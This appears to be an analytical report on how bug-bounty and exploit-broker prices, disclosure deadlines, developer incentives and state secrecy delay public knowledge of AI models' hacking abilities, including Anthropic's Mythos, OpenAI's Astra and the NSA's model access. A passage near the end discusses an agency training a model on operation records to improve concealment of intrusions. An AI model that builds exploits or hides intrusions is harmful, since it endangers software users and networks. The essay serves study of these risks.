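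Google still pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain, and it raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. The Android reward is for a no-click attack that takes lasting control of the security chip in a Pixel phone. On Android, Google is prioritizing the kinds of flaw that AI tools struggle to find. It also expects to pay more in total than in 2025, when it paid a record $17.1 million, so it is buying more flaws at lower prices.

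Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, before the flood of AI reports. With bonuses, a researcher can earn more than $5 million, not far below Crowdfense's offer. In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day waiting period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Many AI reports describe flaws that don't exist, but others are real. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that the iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 flaws, and that Apple credited Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools with finding some of them. The limit also delayed a macOS exploit worth $200,000, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026).

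Smaller programmes have paused their payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies had funded since 2012, paused because AI was helping researchers find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had to stop its own rewards because that fund paid for them. These pauses show that maintainers are short of time for repairs, but they provide little evidence of what an attacker would pay for an exploit.

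### A simple model of an exploit's value

An exploit is useful only until somebody finds and fixes one of the flaws it needs. Suppose access to a target is worth an amount *b* a year to a buyer. The exploit's value to that buyer is then

V = b / (r + λ)

Here *r* is the discount rate, which reflects that a benefit next year is worth slightly less than the same benefit now, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which people find and fix such flaws. If λ stays constant, the exploit still works after *t* years with probability e^(−λt) and lasts 1/λ years on average. Adding up the discounted benefits over all future years gives the formula.

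RAND once estimated the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years, which makes λ about 0.145. With a discount rate of 5%, the exploit is worth b / 0.195, or about 5.1b. If the average life falls to six months, λ is 2 and the value is b / 2.05, or about 0.5b. For a buyer who gains $1 million a year from access, the maximum value of the same exploit falls from about $5.1 million to about $490,000.

We don't know how long zero-days last today, but *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that 6.9 years is almost certainly too long for 2026. D'Antoine calls a zero-day a "half-day" if it is in software that AI models search heavily. Buyers of a half-day have to assume that somebody else will find the flaw soon. In two releases this year, Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome, more than in the previous 23 releases combined.

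Chrome exploits don't necessarily stop working eleven times as fast now, because that depends on how many undiscovered flaws Chrome had before those releases. If it had 2,000, Google removed more than half of them and many attackers will have lost an exploit, but if it had 20,000, Google removed only about 5%. The defenders' AI may also find different flaws from the ones attackers use, although there is some evidence that they overlap. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) cites a Google study in which half of the flaws AI discovered led to remote code execution.

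### Why prices could still rise

The formula gives the most a buyer should pay, but the market price can be much lower. Suppose an intelligence service gains $20 million a year from access to a certain phone. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, the service should be willing to pay up to about $103 million for one, but competition between sellers might keep the price at $5 million. If the average life drops to six months, the limit falls to $9.8 million, and the price could still almost double before the service stopped buying.

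To keep its access, the service also has to buy about two exploits a year instead of one every seven years, or almost 14 times as many. If researchers can't supply that many, buyers will compete for the ones there are. At $5 million each, the yearly bill would rise from about $700,000 to $10 million. Buyers with less to gain would drop out, leaving those willing to pay the most.

Better defences also raise prices, because each new layer requires another flaw. A longer chain of flaws also tends to stop working sooner, since fixing any one of them breaks it. If four flaws last an average of 6.9 years each, independently of one another, a chain that needs all four lasts about 1.7 years on average. If they average six months each, the chain lasts about six and a half weeks. A seller with spare flaws can repair a broken chain, so buyers may increasingly pay for a supply of replacements instead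 of a single exploit. Some of Williams's contracts already included regular payments for follow-on support.

AI works in the opposite direction by making exploits cheaper to produce. It could also reduce demand, because a state with a good enough model can write its own exploits. D'Antoine suggests some customers may already believe they have such a shortcut, and thinks the market could quickly become over- or undersupplied. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that broker prices rise despite better tools because buyers pay more for whatever remains scarce. AISLE sells AI security tools, so it benefits from the view that good discovery systems are not interchangeable, but its argument fits Google's new rewards well.

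### Which price patterns would be informative

The number of sales matters as much as the price. When a product becomes cheaper to make, its price usually falls and people buy more of it. The reverse happens when it becomes harder to make. If price and sales both rise, the most likely reason is higher demand. The table applies this to the prices buyers pay, not to advertised maximums.

| Pattern | Points to | Other possible causes |
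|---|---|---|
| Prices fall for phones, browsers and servers together, and sales rise | AI offence | A large leak of stolen exploits |
| Prices fall for all products, and sales fall too | AI, but for attack or defence | States writing their own exploits, shorter lives, or tighter budgets |
| Prices rise, and sales fall | Better defence | Sanctions or new laws that scare off sellers |
| Prices rise, and sales rise | Neither | A war, new buyers, or more frequent replacement |
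| Simple flaws get cheaper, while full chains do not | AI that is good at finding flaws but not yet at replacing the best exploit writers | Makers finding the simple flaws themselves |
| Full chains fall faster than simple flaws | AI offence, including the hardest steps | The main buyers of chains leaving the market |
| Only one product gets cheaper | Neither | A broker that already has enough exploits for it |
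| Brokers close | Neither, unless buyers say why | Sanctions, fraud, competition, or states writing their own exploits |

The gap between Google's rewards for simple flaws and for exploit chains has widened. If the reward for a simple flaw fell from $5,000 to $500, a $250,000 reward for a chain went from 50 times as much to 500 times as much. But a bounty reflects what a report is worth to Google, which now finds many simple flaws with its own AI. An attacker may still value a flaw that Google would pay little for. The change is good evidence that AI finds many simple flaws, which other results had already shown, but weaker evidence that chains are still hard for AI.

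The top prize already shows signs of being out of date. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported in October that XBOW, the company whose AI system topped HackerOne's US ranking, had used AI to help build a three-flaw Chrome exploit chain that ran code on Windows. The work took six days. Chains of this kind can earn $250,000 from Google, which would be more than $40,000 for each day of work. If many teams could do this, Google would soon receive many claims for the full reward and would probably cut it. A cut in that prize, or a jump in the number of full chains Google pays for, would be much stronger evidence of AI's progress than the cut for simple flaws.

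A broker's departure is harder to interpret. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes Nvwa, a Chinese programme for buying security flaws. Nvwa's website has disappeared, but nobody has shown that AI was the reason.

### Do prices lead or lag?

Brokers' public price lists change too slowly to reflect rapid drops in the cost of finding flaws. According to TrendAI, Crowdfense's list in early 2026 was still the one from 2024. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the cost of finding one serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine with public models fell from $43 in July to $4 in September. Finding a flaw is also only part of the work of building an exploit chain, so the price of a finished chain wouldn't have to fall by nearly as much.

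Bounty programmes respond to AI progress within months. Anthropic announced the first 500 serious flaws found by its AI in February 2026, Google was overwhelmed with reports by March, and Apple introduced its limits in June. But like capture-the-flag results, bounties mostly reflect publicly available models, not unreleased ones or those an intelligence service runs for itself.

The prices buyers actually pay could give people inside the trade an early sign of AI's progress. If a large intelligence service began writing its own exploits with AI and cancelled its orders, its brokers might notice before any developer announced a similar model. But they would have little reason to tell the public that their business was shrinking. D'Antoine does write that the days of "exquisite, hand-crafted exploits are dead or numbered", but she also expects skilled researchers to become more important, and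 her company depends on them.

Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because so few of the best exploits are sold. Suppose brokers buy five iPhone chains a year, and the standard deviation of their prices is half the average price. The average of the five would then vary by about 22% from year to year by chance alone. A real fall of 20% could easily go unnoticed for several years.

Politics can also change exploit prices when the technology stays the same. On 24 February 2026, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero and a second broker, according to TechCrunch's *Treasury sanctions Russian zero-day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026). Researchers who sell to a sanctioned company risk prosecution, so the company may have to pay them more. Brokers that serve Western governments might get more offers and pay less. Someone who saw only one of these changes could mistake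 the higher prices for a sign of better defences, or the lower prices for a sign of AI progress.

The few real prices that become public usually emerge after an arrest or a leak. Williams signed his first contract with the Russian broker in 2022 and pleaded guilty in October 2025. If AI halved the price of a phone exploit chain tomorrow and the evidence took as long to come out, outsiders would learn of it in 2030.

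## How long do disclosure rules and developers' interests hide results?

Evidence of what exploits actually sell for can take years to become public. AI developers publish much sooner, but they have to wait for software makers to fix a flaw before describing it in detail. They also choose when to tell the public that a model has a dangerous skill.

### From ability to published details

A flaw that an AI finds becomes public in six steps. A model becomes able to find it, someone uses the model to search for flaws, and someone checks the result. The finder then tells the software's maker, the maker ships a fix, and the finder publishes the details.

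With Mythos Preview, the first step is hard to date because Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for hacking. Anthropic (2026) dates the second to February, when it began searching open-source software with an early version of the model. It announced the model about two months later, on 7 April. By then, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few. They noted that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest, so the first published examples understated what the model could do.

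### The 90-day deadline and its replacements

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes the details only after a fix or an agreed deadline, usually 90 days. Without a deadline, the maker could leave the flaw unfixed for years. After a fix, the finder usually waits about 45 more days so that users can install it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If the fix arrives on day 90, the public may not see the details until about day 135.

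From 2021, Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, used a similar rule that gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 days to install the fix. It announced a new policy in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers with AI are more likely to find the same ones. She also argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. If so, the 30-day wait mainly keeps the details from people who aren't attackers.

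Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies these deadlines to flaws reported from 1 January 2027 and cuts the wait between a fix and publication of the details to 30 days. The public should see the details of a serious flaw within about 60 days of the report, or 74 if the maker gets a two-week extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker's deadline is seven days.

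AI strengthens the case for shorter deadlines because it can make attackers more likely to find the same flaw independently before it is fixed. For example, if attackers have a 2% chance of finding it each month, their chance over three months is about 6%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance is 49% over three months but only 20% over one. A short deadline can also do harm, because if the maker can't meet it, publication reveals an unfixed flaw to every attacker.

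China has a much shorter deadline for telling the government. Its 2021 regulations on flaws in network products give makers two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The regulations encourage researchers to report flaws there too, but generally forbid them to publish details before a fix is ready or to give unpublished details to any foreigner except the maker. If an American AI developer reports a flaw to a company that sells the product in China, Chinese officials could know about it months before the public does. Flaws found by Chinese AI developers could stay hidden from the public even longer.

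### Project Glasswing's backlog

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. In the first month or so, Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic also separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures for those scans show how much remains hidden.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, leaving 86% unfixed. The unfixed share rises to 94% if we include another 827 serious flaws that Anthropic had confirmed but not yet reported, and to 99% if we count all 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview itself rated as serious. Only 65 of the 75 fixes came with a public advisory, and Anthropic was still withholding its analysis of a flaw in the encryption software wolfSSL after the fix came out.

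The next table covers flaws of all severities. The May figures for reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
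| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Fixed, as a share of those suspected | 0.4% | 1.7% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed, some maintainers fixed flaws without saying so, and many had too much work. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The deadlines no longer explain much, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

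Anthropic has also been slow to publish flaws once their deadlines pass. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not revealed after more than 90 days. It also pointed out that one part of Anthropic's policy promised details as soon as a fix was out, while another part promised them 45 days later. In November some serious flaws were still unpublished after their deadlines. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and will start publishing the unfixed flaws on 1 January 2027. A burst of newly public flaws in January would therefore be poor evidence that AI had suddenly improved.

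The largest delay now seems to come before the disclosure deadline starts. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave totals of more than 29,000 suspected flaws and about 6,000 that people had reviewed. By 2 November, the first total had grown by almost 9,000 and the second by only a few hundred. Anthropic has sent more than 3,000 reports to maintainers without an outside review. Even so, it has reported only 13% of the suspected flaws, so no deadline is running for the other 87%.

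The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's comparison on OSS-Fuzz programs suggests that it is better than Anthropic's own older models, but Schneier is right about the missing details. For example, Anthropic has published two sets of figures that differ widely on how reliable its severity ratings are. By May, reviewers had checked some of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed that only 62% of those were that serious. The share calculated from a chart on the November dashboard is 96%. The chart covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it probably omits many that reviewers rejected or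 downgraded. The 62% is therefore a better guide to the unreviewed backlog.

### What a published hash can prove

A developer can prove that it had a finding on a certain date without revealing what it was. It writes the details in a file and runs the file through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short code. Anthropic used SHA-3 in April, with 56-character codes. Changing one comma would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or make another file with the same code.

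The developer publishes the code at once and the file after the flaw is fixed. Anyone can then run the file through the same function. If the codes match, the developer must have had exactly that file when it published the code.

Carlini and colleagues published 15 such codes in April. They acknowledged that while a file is secret, its code proves nothing about the contents, and the file could be empty. The file also can't prove that an AI found the flaw or wrote the exploit without help. A dishonest developer could publish codes for 100 doubtful findings and later reveal only the ten that turned out to be real.

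Anthropic's dashboard makes this kind of selection easier to notice. On 2 November it listed 7,349 codes. When Anthropic withdraws a finding, it marks the entry but keeps the code listed. Each entry at first shows only the code and a date. Once Anthropic has told the maintainer, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. The first date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the code appeared online, so proving the date requires an independent copy of the page from that time.

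One of the April codes is for a way past a phone's lock screen, and another is for a remote attack that crashes an operating system. They sound like the Android and Windows attacks that Anthropic described on 27 October. If they are the same, Anthropic had both exploits at least 203 days before it described them. But it attributed the October attacks to an unreleased research model and the April ones to Mythos Preview, so they may be different. Comparing the files with the April codes would show whether they are the same.

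### Dating the five exploit chains

Anthropic published all five chains together, although the makers had fixed the flaws at very different times. The fix dates below come from The Hacker News. The last column shows when Anthropic would have published each chain if it had waited exactly 45 days after the fix.

| Target | Fix available | Days until Anthropic's account | 45 days after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
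| Windows | April 2026 | 180–209 | 16 May to 14 June |
| Safari | 29 June | 120 | 13 August |
| Linux | 15 October | 12 | 29 November |
| Chrome | 20 October | 7 | 4 December |
| Android | No public record found | Unknown | Unknown |

The 45-day rule doesn't explain any of these waits. Anthropic could have described the Safari chain 75 days earlier, but it described the Linux chain 33 days before the usual wait was over. Most likely, Anthropic wanted to present the chains together and published soon after the last fix. If so, the maker that took longest to release a fix delayed the news about all the other chains. Publishing the Linux chain so soon also had a drawback, because some Linux users couldn't yet get the fix.

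The full lag is longer than the table shows, because the table starts at the fix's release. Before that, the model had to find the flaws and build the exploit, people had to check the work, and the software's maker had to write the fix. If Google took the full 90 days to fix the Chrome flaws, Anthropic reported them around 22 July, and the public learned of them 97 days after the report and seven days after the fix. The Windows date also suggests the research model isn't very new. If that model found the Windows flaw, Anthropic was using some version of the model by April at the latest, when the public had only just heard of Mythos Preview.

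Users may still be exposed after all these steps. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) explains a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most servers' firmware (the software that starts the machine). Anthropic published the explanation even though the fix could take months to reach the servers. Waiting until every machine was safe would have delayed publication by months.

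### Why developers stay quiet or speak up

Preventing misuse is the strongest reason to withhold the details of an exploit, which would help attackers immediately, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the news that a model can write such exploits. Competition might better explain why developers withhold that news, since rivals could learn from an announcement that a method works, and possibly where to look. A developer can also avoid awkward questions about safety by not mentioning an unreleased model.

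Customers and governments can want secrecy too. Glasswing's partners, including the Pentagon, at first had to keep their findings confidential. According to Tech Brew, the partners had asked for this. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic relaxed the terms after criticism that they left smaller organisations exposed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" about delaying the model. That doesn't show that the government asked OpenAI to withhold anything. But a successful request for secrecy would probably stay secret, so we can't infer much from not having heard of one.

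Developers also have good reasons to announce early. A warning gives defenders time to prepare and makes the developer look capable and responsible. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* notes that some people saw Anthropic's caution about Mythos as partly marketing. The caution could easily have been both sincere and useful as marketing, since a model that seems too dangerous to release also advertises the company's other products.

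A claim is more credible when it goes against the developer's interests. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra required stronger safeguards, and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, so the rating is better evidence than a boast about a finished product. These consequences also give a developer a reason to interpret borderline results as falling just short of the threshold, so the lack of a Critical rating is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Competition probably makes it hard to keep a major advance quiet for more than a few months, because a rival might announce a similar one first. A government that developed such a model for its own use would not face this pressure.

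### OpenAI's announcements about Astra

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it issued its first public warning the next day. The warning included few details of the tests, so outsiders learned that OpenAI was worried but not exactly why.

On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI confirmed the rating and described the browser and operating-system exploits. It couldn't give details of two zero-days Astra had found because it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it limited access to the strongest hacking abilities. Most outside researchers therefore couldn't repeat the tests. AISI supported the Critical rating on 1 December, 116 days after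 OpenAI's first warning.

Astra may have had the ability for some time before August. It was already in training when OpenAI paused some of that work after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

### How long the delay is, and what could shorten it

These cases suggest that when a developer wants to announce a new hacking ability, the public hears about it between one day (Astra) and two months (Mythos Preview) after the developer finds out. Details that outsiders can check usually take longer, roughly three to seven months from when the model finds the flaw. Some take even longer. The Windows account came at least six months after the fix, and thousands of suspected flaws are still waiting for review. If a developer chooses to say nothing, the delay has no upper limit.

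Developers could shorten the delay by giving outside testers access before release and by publishing totals and hashes as soon as they have them. Anthropic's new deadlines will also help, but they start only once it has told the maker about a flaw. If a model finds a serious flaw on 1 January 2027 and Anthropic reports it the same day, the details should be public by about 2 March. If four months pass before a person has checked the flaw, they won't be public until about 30 June. Faster checking, perhaps by other AI models, could save more time than another cut in the deadlines.

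## How far ahead of public knowledge have states been?

AI developers usually publish their results within months, but intelligence agencies have kept some discoveries secret for much longer. Past cases give a rough idea of how far ahead a state could be today without outsiders knowing. The table lists five well-known cases, with the date by which a state, or a company working with one, had the secret and the date when outsiders discovered it independently or exposed it.

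| Secret | Kind of lead | In secret hands by | Public by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | Technique | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| A practical version of it (GCHQ) | Technique | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | Technique | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
| One of the zero-days in Stuxnet | Flaw | 2008 | Mid-2010 | About 2 years |
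| The flaw behind EternalBlue (NSA) | Flaw | Early 2012 at the latest | April 2017 | More than 5 years |
| Stuxnet itself | Operation | June 2009 at the latest | June 2010 | At least 1 year |
| The Equation Group's spying | Operation | 2001 | February 2015 | About 14 years |

These gaps are of different kinds. An agency with a secret technique can do something that nobody outside has worked out how to do. An agency that keeps a flaw secret knows about one mistake, which it may have found by methods everybody uses. And an operation can go unnoticed for years even if it uses familiar techniques, because the victims aren't looking in the right place. A state would have a lead in technique if it secretly had a better hacking model than any AI company, but only an unnoticed operation if it secretly used a model that anyone can buy.

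### Two secret techniques

Until 1970, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. James Ellis of the British agency GCHQ realised that this wasn't necessary if the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the idea came to him in bed one night and the proof took a few minutes. He couldn't find a practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. In Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product to the sender, who uses it to scramble the message. Only someone who knows the two primes can unscramble it, and working them out from the product is extremely hard.

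Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published almost the same method as Cocks's in 1977. A third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, had already found the way of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman described in November 1976. Williamson did not write it up until August of that year, three months before their description, although Ellis recalled that Williamson had thought of it much earlier. GCHQ did not officially disclose any of this until 1997, according to a U.S. Department of Defense profile of Diffie. By then the public had been using the technique for two decades.

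GCHQ's lead was also narrow. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's researchers never thought of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. Ellis acknowledged that nobody at the agency had anticipated another family of methods that academics published in 1977.

IBM was much further ahead with differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. The machine mixes the same secret key into both messages, so the key's effect cancels out at important points. Some differences in the output then appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

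Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, by 1974. The team designed DES, which became the US standard cipher in 1977, to resist the method. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret. Publishing them would have revealed the method and weakened the US advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the method in 1988, and Sean Murphy was the first to publish it, in 1990.

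Outsiders had a clue all along, because DES was public and IBM wouldn't explain parts of it. The designers were keeping quiet about something that made the cipher stronger, but many people guessed that they had hidden a weakness. An odd silence from well-informed people can be a real signal, but outsiders may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### How the flaws and operations came out

In June 2010 the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda identified Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, after the code had spread beyond its target. Kaspersky later found that Fanny, an older spying program, had used two of Stuxnet's zero-days in 2008. Stuxnet's developers added one in June 2009 and the other in March 2010. Nobody had noticed Fanny at the time, so the flaw added in 2010 had been in use for about two years before the public heard of it.

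Fanny belonged to the Equation Group, which many researchers believe is part of the NSA. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) exposed the group, which had infected thousands of victims since 2001 and ran more than 100 servers in several countries. The group may have operated for more than 14 years before it was exposed, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Kasperky Lab Unveils ‘Equation’* dates some of its server registrations to 1996. Even a very large operation can therefore escape notice for more than a decade, although far fewer companies were looking for such intruders in 2001 than today.

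EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows, became public through a leak. Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, reports that the agency used it for more than five years, and that some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the NSA warned Microsoft after the theft but did not warn the public. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and the next month WannaCry, a program that locks victims' files, used it to spread around the world. Without the leak, the NSA might have kept the flaw secret for years longer.

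### RAND's study of zero-day lifetimes

Three flaws or operations can't show what is typical. The best public data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart. They obtained records of more than 200 real zero-days and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. They seem to have agreed to keep the supplier secret, since Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* notes that they don't name it.

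On average, 6.9 years passed between someone privately discovering a flaw and the public learning of it. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than 1.5 years and a quarter for more than 9.5, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. The researchers found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret. Writing a working exploit took a median of only 22 days, Federal Times reports, a small part of the time an owner could use the flaw. Faster exploit-writing alone would barely have changed how long flaws stayed secret, but faster discovery by other people could have shortened that time a lot.

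In those years other people rarely found the same flaw. For a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year, so an agency with 100 secret flaws would have lost about six this way in the first year. That rate doesn't fit perfectly with the average life of 6.9 years, which would mean a risk of about 13.5% a year if the risk were constant. It is safer to treat both figures as rough.

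Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that it shows when flaws became public, not when a rival agency found them and also kept them secret. If Russia's intelligence services had known about half the flaws, the study would still have counted those flaws as undiscovered.

All the data also predate AI that can search code. If AI raised the yearly rate of rediscovery from 5.7% to 50%, an agency's stockpile of 100 flaws would shrink to 50 in a year and to about six in four years, unless the agency added new ones. AI could reduce a state's lead in known flaws even if the state had the same AI as everybody else.

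### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

An agency that finds a flaw can use it for spying or report it to the maker, who can fix it for everyone. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010. The White House published rules for it in November 2017. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies have a few days to say whether the decision affects them. A board then tries to reach agreement and votes if it can't. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, the military, and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury.

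The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. However, the rules allow an agreement with a foreign partner or a private seller to prevent the government from reporting a flaw, so an agency that buys an exploit on condition of secrecy may be unable to disclose the underlying flaw.

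EternalBlue shows how little the earlier version of the process could achieve. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the NSA seems to have put EternalBlue through the process only once it could no longer prevent the leak. Schneier complained in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that outsiders couldn't tell whether all flaws went through the process.

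Faster rediscovery should lead the board to report more flaws. Suppose a flaw brings in intelligence worth $10 million a year, and a rival who found it would do $100 million of damage. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the expected damage is $5.7 million a year, so keeping the flaw secret looks worthwhile. At 20%, it is $20 million, so the board should report the flaw. Real decisions involve values that nobody can price this precisely. Still, if the NSA suddenly began reporting many more flaws to software makers, that would be a weak sign that it expected others to find them soon.

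### Why the known cases can mislead

We can only count secrets that came out, so the average gap looks shorter than it is. Suppose an agency made ten secret discoveries in 2015, of which five stay secret for five years and five for twenty. In 2026, outsiders would know about only the first five and would calculate an average gap of five years, although the true average is 12.5. RAND's study partly avoids this problem because almost 40% of the flaws in its data were still secret.

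Other biases make agencies look better than they are. An agency has no reason to announce that it spent ten years on a method that failed, or that it learned something important from a student's paper. People also remember and write about the most impressive cases more than those in which an agency was only a few weeks ahead of academics.

Agencies also buy exploits from brokers, so having a zero-day doesn't prove that an agency could have found it itself. The researcher who sold the exploit had the same knowledge, and may have sold similar exploits to other governments. An agency with a large budget could own hundreds of zero-days without being more skilled than the best private researchers.

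The cases are also old, and the two clear leads in technique began when few people outside governments and a handful of companies worked on cryptography. GCHQ's lead on a practical method lasted only 3.4 years as academics joined the field. Thousands of people now work on AI and software security, so a lead of 16 years would be much harder to keep.

### Could an agency be years ahead in AI?

A lead of several years in the models themselves seems very unlikely. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a five-year lead would mean that an agency's model could do hacking tasks about 7,000 times as long as the best public model could. The agency would have needed something like today's models in 2021. Unlike Ellis, who needed only a few minutes and an idea, it would also have needed huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and enough power to run them.

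Private companies now build the strongest known models and own most of the computers that run them. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that US officials rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and that some thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. A government with a much better model of its own would probably have worried less about Anthropic's computing power.

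An agency could still get more out of the same model than anybody else. It can give the model stolen source code, intercepted passwords and maps of foreign networks, and it has experienced operators who can take over when the model gets stuck. Most importantly, it may have decades of records of its own operations, including which ones the victims noticed. Training a model on these records could make it better at concealment, the skill in which GPT-6 Astra barely progressed. But to train a company's model this way, the agency would need either the weights or the company's help, and the records may be too few or too messy to improve the model much.

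The historical gaps therefore don't all apply equally today. An agency's lead in AI models, if it has one, is probably a matter of months, and its lead in knowing about particular flaws may shrink as others search the same software. An operation could still go unnoticed for years, since that depends more on the victims.

### The NSA's access to frontier models

American agencies have had early access to some of the strongest models. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 2026) reported that the NSA was among about 40 organisations that could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced twelve days earlier. British agencies had access through AISI. Ordinary customers had nothing comparable until OpenAI released Astra in September. The NSA therefore had access about five months before they did, without having developed anything itself.

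How the NSA uses the models is less certain. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a claim that the NSA uses Mythos in attacks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a later New York Times report that describes the use as experimental. According to that report, the NSA tests the defences of US military networks and checks how well Mythos finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding a weakness in a foreign network is a large part of attacking it, so the two accounts may describe the same work.

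In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If accurate, this would be among the most important pieces of evidence about hardened targets. But Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA's own testers had used Mythos to check the security of internal networks. Such testers may start inside the network, past the isolation that protects it from everyone else. The NSA knows how the test went and who was watching for the attack, but the public has only these conflicting accounts.

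According to the same article, some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 when the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. The administration later lifted the restrictions. An agency that depends on a company's model can lose it because of a dispute it has no part in, a risk GCHQ did not face with Ellis's proof.

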